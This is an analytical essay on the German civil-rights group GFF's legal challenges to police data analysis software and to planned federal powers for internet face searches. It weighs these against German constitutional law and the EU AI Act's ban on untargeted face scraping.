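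Roland Wagner of the Hessian interior ministry, whom the CDU/CSU had nominated as an expert, defended the software, mainly arguing that it analyses data that police already hold and have collected lawfully. These data are stored in separate systems that officers otherwise have to search one by one. An average child abuse case in Hesse involves 3.2 terabytes of data. In one such case, investigators used hessenDATA to search 61 seized items and found that two suspects had been on the same Wi-Fi network at the same time. Location data from photos placed the network on Mallorca. According to Wagner, the investigation led to further offenders and a one-year-old foster child was rescued as a result.

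Ruf answers that the law under which police collected each record does not cover what the software can learn from all of them together. The software can find patterns and build a profile of someone's personality, which no officer could do by hand. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor whom the SPD had nominated, agreed that such analysis also amounts to collecting new information and therefore needs its own legal power. The police argument fails on this point because the Constitutional Court had already rejected the idea that lawful collection is enough.

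As with face recognition, Ruf found no such power in federal law. The rules on dragnet searches did not apply, because they require police to set the search criteria in advance, whereas data analysis can produce the criteria itself. Ministry approval could not replace a law.

GFF also advised the Bundestag against passing a law on police data analysis. Police files contain many people who have done nothing wrong, and even asking the police what data they hold about you creates an entry. Ruf warned that software could wrongly connect such people with crimes and reinforce discrimination in the records. If the Bundestag legislated anyway, GFF said, it should exclude case-management files, phone-mast data, seized items and internet data from the analysis. It should also bar the software from learning from police data and allow analysis only when there is a concrete danger to weighty interests.

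The opinion is less convincing on the benefits. Ruf called the success stories anecdotal and argued that nobody had shown that they resulted from the software rather than other investigative powers. That criticism of the evidence is fair, but the Mallorca analysis relied on seized items, which GFF wanted to exclude because they often contain data about uninvolved people. A rule that admitted devices seized from suspects but excluded witnesses' files would address much of GFF's concern while restricting investigators less. Ruf's stronger point was that Hesse's own representatives had described the main benefit at the Constitutional Court's hearing as a clear, searchable view of existing databases. Police could have that view without software that looks for patterns.

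Neither Ruf's opinion nor GFF's web pages on data analysis and its Bavarian case mention the AI Act, although the European Parliament had approved it a month before the opinion. Ruf warned that using the software before there is a concrete danger blurs the line with machine-made forecasts of how dangerous someone is. Ruf based this warning on the standard set by the 2023 judgment and did not ask for a general ban on prediction. GFF's Franziska Görlitz went further in heise online's *Police Data Analysis*, saying that systems like Gotham do not just match data but are "extremely complex predictive policing or prediction and analysis systems". That may be true of some uses, but whether a system links data or makes a forecast can decide whether the AI Act's ban applies.

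### Bavaria and the state laws of 2025

In July 2025, GFF took Bavaria to the Federal Constitutional Court with the support of the Chaos Computer Club. In the complaint (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*, 2025), Moini represents eight people who challenge Article 61a of the Bavarian Police Tasks Act, on which the police base their use of VeRA. According to GFF's *Black box Palantir*, Article 61a lets police analyse data before any danger exists and not only for particularly serious crimes, without clear limits or protection against software errors. GFF also says Bavaria's police used VeRA for at least a year before they had any legal basis.

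The complainants include a criminal defence lawyer and members of a support group for football fans. In the heise online interview *Police data analysis*, Görlitz explained that people in such roles are at particular risk because their work brings them into constant contact with people the police have on file, so software that looks for connections is likely to find them.

The Bavarian case and GFF's June 2024 complaint against Hesse's revised law were still pending in spring 2026. In February 2026 the court declined to hear GFF's complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia, which had extensively changed its law a few months earlier. That refusal does not mean the new law is constitutional.

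North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg both amended their police laws in November 2025, with very different results. The comparison below uses Verfassungsblog's account of the two laws.

| Type of data | GFF's advice to the Bundestag (2024) | Baden-Württemberg | North Rhine-Westphalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bugged homes and covert searches of computers | Exclude | Excluded | Allowed if essential to avert a present danger to life, body or liberty |
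| Case files, including those on witnesses | Exclude | Included as a rule | No limit in the law |
| Phone-mast data | Exclude | Only for a concrete or specific danger | No limit in the law |
| Internet data | Exclude | Separately stored data, where necessary in a particular case | No limit in the law |

North Rhine-Westphalia also lifted its ban on self-learning systems. Verfassungsblog concludes that the state's law does not meet the constitutional requirements, because it leaves essential limits to internal police guidelines. Baden-Württemberg's law comes closer to the court's demand that the legislature set the limits itself, but data about a person who reports a stolen bicycle can still be included in the analysis.

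GFF (2025) objected to a draft law in Saxony-Anhalt on similar grounds. The federal interior ministry has since drafted its own police powers, which GFF's *Stellungnahme der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V. im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung* (2026) calls largely unconstitutional.

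## Police face searches on the internet

The federal drafts of 2026 would also let police use a photo of a suspect to search the internet for the same face. Private companies already sell such searches. PimEyes lets anyone upload a portrait and see where else that face appears online. Clearview AI, a US company, offers a similar service to police forces and other authorities.

A search takes seconds because the company has already collected and processed the pictures. Its crawlers, programs that move from one web page to the next, copy the pictures they find. Other software detects the faces, and a neural network converts each face into a template, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce more similar templates for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. The company stores each template with the address of its web page,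 in an index that keeps similar templates close together. The index includes everyone whose picture the crawlers happened to find. When a customer uploads a photo, the system computes its template, finds the most similar ones in the index and shows the pages they came from. Someone still has to check these likely matches.

### What Article 5(1)(e) prohibits

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. The prohibition has applied since February 2025 and, unlike the ban on live identification, has no exemptions for police. Under the Commission's guidelines, scraping is untargeted if it does not focus on particular people or groups, and a temporary collection counts as a database.

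In GFF's opinion of June 2024, Ruf wrote that this probably makes using systems like PimEyes or Clearview clearly unlawful, but saw gaps where face images are collected in a targeted way or people are recognised by other traits, such as voice or gait.

Another difficulty is that the prohibition refers to systems that build a database, and a detective who submits one photo to an existing database does not obviously use such a system. A police lawyer could argue that only the company breaches the Act. An opponent could reply that the crawler and the search page form a single system, so everyone who searches also uses the part that scrapes.

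### From the security package of 2024 to the bills of 2026

The plan for police searches dates from the weeks after 23 August 2024, when an attacker killed three people at a festival in Solingen. On 9 September the governing Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats introduced the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), as part of a "security package". According to *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026), the package failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and the coalition then collapsed. One power did become law, in Section 15b of the Asylum Act, which already allows the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees to compare asylum seekers' photos with images online.

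The Social Democrats (SPD) and Greens tried again in January 2025 with the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der polizeilichen Befugnisse* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), but the legislative term ended before it could pass. The next government, a coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD, revived the plan. According to the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), the German association of computer scientists, new ministry drafts became public in July 2025 and the cabinet planned to adopt them in October. Instead, the interior ministry produced revised versions dated 9 March 2026, which GFF commented on.

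The cabinet presented its bills at the end of April. One covers the police powers that need no consent from the Bundesrat, another covers counter-terrorism and requires that consent, and a third amends the Code of Criminal Procedure. The Bundestag first debated the bills on 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). Opponents had by then gathered more than 167,000 signatures, according to Baack's *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026). The bills were still before the Bundestag's interior committee on 21 September, when it heard eight experts.

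A separate reform of the Federal Police Act went faster. taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported in July that the Bundestag had voted to let the Federal Police compare biometric data live. The act reached the required majority of all members only in a second vote on 25 September, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). A specific federal law of this kind would have overridden the ban GFF proposed for the BDSG.

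### What the police could do

The main provision on internet searches is section 9a in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026). It would allow the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) to collect publicly accessible data with biometric features from the internet and compare them with data it can already access. The BKA could do this only if specific facts point to a crime of considerable importance, committed or expected, and the investigation would otherwise be hopeless or much harder. It could not make comparisons with live data or use images from bugged homes or covert searches of computers. Similar provisions cover counter-terrorism, the protection of politicians and the work of the Federal Police.

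If the BKA cannot carry out the comparison itself, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, it may pass the task to a public or private body in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. It may use a body outside the EU if none inside the EU can reasonably do the comparison and the search is necessary to protect national security.

The case of Daniela Klette shows why police want this power. Klette, an alleged former member of the Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for decades when a journalist ran old wanted photos of her through PimEyes in 2023 and found recent pictures from a Berlin capoeira club. Police arrested her in Berlin in February 2024, after what they said was a tip from the public. The journalist's search may not have led to the arrest, but it showed that a private citizen could find pictures in an afternoon that investigators were not allowed to search for in the same way.

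### GFF's argument from the scraping ban

The drafts would require police to delete the images they collect as soon as the comparison is over, which rules out a standing database of faces. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, 2026) approves of this rule and considers it necessary because both Article 5(1)(e) and the German constitution forbid such a database.

The government has since loosened that rule. The version GFF read, the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), let the BKA keep only data that offered a concrete lead in the original case. The May bill also lets it keep data that offers a lead in "another" case. Police still could not keep every face they found, but they could keep some pictures from a search for one suspect to use in other investigations.

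Deleting the data may also do less to satisfy the Act than GFF assumes. If a temporary collection counts as a database, police who scraped the web indiscriminately for a single search would breach the prohibition even if they deleted everything an hour later.

GFF then makes a technical argument, based on *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, a report that the search engine expert Lewandowski wrote for AlgorithmWatch in September 2025. The report found that searching the whole internet afresh for each comparison is impossible in practice because it would take far too long. Ordinary search engines use databases for the same reason. By a rough calculation, a crawler that copied and analysed 10,000 pictures a second would need more than eleven days for ten billion pictures, and police would have to start again for the next suspect.

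More computers would shorten the wait, so the finding is about cost and practicality, not physical possibility. AlgorithmWatch campaigns against the bills, but Köver reports that the Bundestag's research service also concluded that a photo search needs such a database.

GFF concludes that police have only two options. They can search small, known parts of the internet, such as public Facebook groups or channels, but then the power has a very narrow use and probably limited benefits. Or they can turn to a private company that already has a database.

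A narrow search is more useful than GFF acknowledges. If investigators have a picture of an unknown attacker and know which extremist channels the attacker's group uses, searching those channels could produce a name. Such a search would also be the easiest to defend under the AI Act, because it looks for one person in a limited set of sources. The gap for targeted collection, which Ruf criticised in 2024, would therefore keep the new power partly lawful. But a narrow search could not repeat the Klette search, in which nobody knew where to look.

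The government clearly has private companies in mind as well. The bill's introduction states that police may cooperate with third parties, including outside the EU. According to GFF, the ministry's explanatory memorandum also counts data as publicly accessible even if users must register or pay for them, so the power would extend to commercial databases. The bill's cost estimate includes more than 20 million euros a year for data analysis technology, but no comparable sum for a face search engine. This is consistent with a plan to buy searches from others, although the estimate for the BKA does not show the two tasks separately.

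Remarks by the BKA's vice-president, Martina Link, at the September hearing supported GFF's prediction. She welcomed the possibility of using providers like PimEyes, because the authorities would then not have to collect and store public images themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Link thus agreed with GFF that police may not do this themselves, but they disagree about whether police may have a provider do it for them.

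### Can police use someone else's database?

GFF answers that the constitution binds the state to the law, so the state cannot use an unlawful service. In GFF's view, PimEyes and similar companies breach both the scraping ban and data protection law. In 2022, the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes that could lead to a fine. GFF's argument applies whether or not a detective who uploads a photo "uses" a prohibited system, but it depends on the company breaking the law, which the opening of proceedings does not establish.

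Companies in the EU are under the same legal limits as the police, so they would have the same technical problem. GFF fears that the police will normally use providers outside the EU. The national security condition should prevent this if the term has its ordinary meaning, since a search for a bank robber has nothing to do with national security. But GFF objects that the drafts do not define the term and that German police law does not otherwise use it. If the government means terrorism, espionage, sabotage and comparable crimes, GFF wants the law to list them.

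The condition may also have a purpose under EU law. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems that are not offered in the EU if their results are used there exclusively for national security. A system from a US company without customers in Europe could qualify, but the case would be much harder to make for PimEyes because anyone in Germany can open it in a browser. It is also doubtful that a criminal investigation into a terrorist attack serves national security "exclusively", because the Act treats the prosecution of crimes as law enforcement.

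GFF argues that the state may not escape its own legal limits by using a foreign database, even one that is legal where it operates. It cites the Constitutional Court's 2020 judgment on foreign intelligence surveillance, GFF's best-known case, which required safeguards against using foreign partners to get round German law. That judgment concerned intelligence services rather than commercial search engines, but the risk is similar. The drafts increase this risk by letting the BKA waive the usual requirement that recipients process police data only for the purpose for which they received it. A company could then keep a suspect's photo and use it for something else.

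### GFF's other objections

Most of the opinion's remaining criticism of the searches rests on the German constitution. The government bill kept the rules that GFF had criticised.

| Issue | Section 9a of the government bill | GFF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Crimes of considerable importance, especially those that justify phone tapping | A closed list of especially serious crimes |
| People police may search for | Suspects and people who pose a danger, but also witnesses, informants and uninvolved people | Only suspects and people who pose a danger |
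| Court approval | Only for searches by bodies outside the EU | For every search |
| Private providers outside the EU | Allowed under conditions | Excluded |
| Notifying the people concerned | No duty | A duty to notify |

GFF demands a higher threshold because it considers the intrusion serious. It argues that a search potentially affects everyone whose face is online, including people who never agreed to have their picture published. The images can reveal political views or sexual orientation, as can footage from cameras in public places. In a June 2025 ruling on police spyware, the Constitutional Court found that many of the crimes for which police may tap phones are not especially serious. GFF applies the same standard to face searches.

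The government compares the searches with video surveillance and number-plate checks, for which the court has accepted lower thresholds. Markus Löffelmann, the law professor who had also criticised the federal Palantir plans, rejected this comparison at the hearing. He considers the data more sensitive and the bill's thresholds and safeguards insufficient. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP disagreed, arguing that the bill clearly separates public data from private communication. That distinction would protect private chats, but it would not protect people whose friends post photos of them publicly without asking.

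GFF wants to exclude witnesses from these searches altogether, which goes rather far. If a photo shows a bystander who saw a murder, police have a good reason to find that person. The bill permits such searches only to identify or locate someone, and only if the person's interests do not outweigh the need. The lack of court approval and notification is harder to defend, since witnesses who never learn that police sent their face to a search company cannot challenge the decision.

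Asylum seekers would lose protections they have now. The ministry says its changes align section 15b with the new police rules. GFF replies that the changes remove the protection of the most intimate private matters and the duty to inform people beforehand, and that they allow private providers. It wants the section 15b power abolished, because checking someone's identity does not require a full picture of their life online.

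### From a weak law to a useful one

In 2024 GFF treated the AI Act mainly as a law with too many gaps, which Germany should close with its own ban. In 2026 it used one of the Act's prohibitions to oppose powers that Germany wanted to create. The positions are compatible, because EU law sets a minimum that member states may exceed. The political situation also differed, since the government in 2024 had promised to rule out face recognition and GFF was asking it to keep that promise. By 2026 GFF was trying to stop a different government from expanding face recognition.

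Unlike the BDSG ban that GFF proposed, Article 5(1)(e) of the Act cannot be repealed by a Bundestag majority, and German courts must disregard any national law that conflicts with it.

The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not remove this advantage. The scraping ban was still in force at the September hearing, where both the BKA and AlgorithmWatch relied on it. GFF's April opinion mentions the Omnibus only in a footnote in its part on data analysis, as a proposal that might delay the high-risk rules further. GFF argues that the German legislature must provide the safeguards itself until those rules apply, a demand that the postponement makes more pressing.

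The bills cover all biometric features, so police could also search the internet for a voice. The prohibition in Article 5(1)(e) covers only faces, as Ruf warned in 2024, so GFF would have to rely on data protection law and the constitution to challenge a database of voices.
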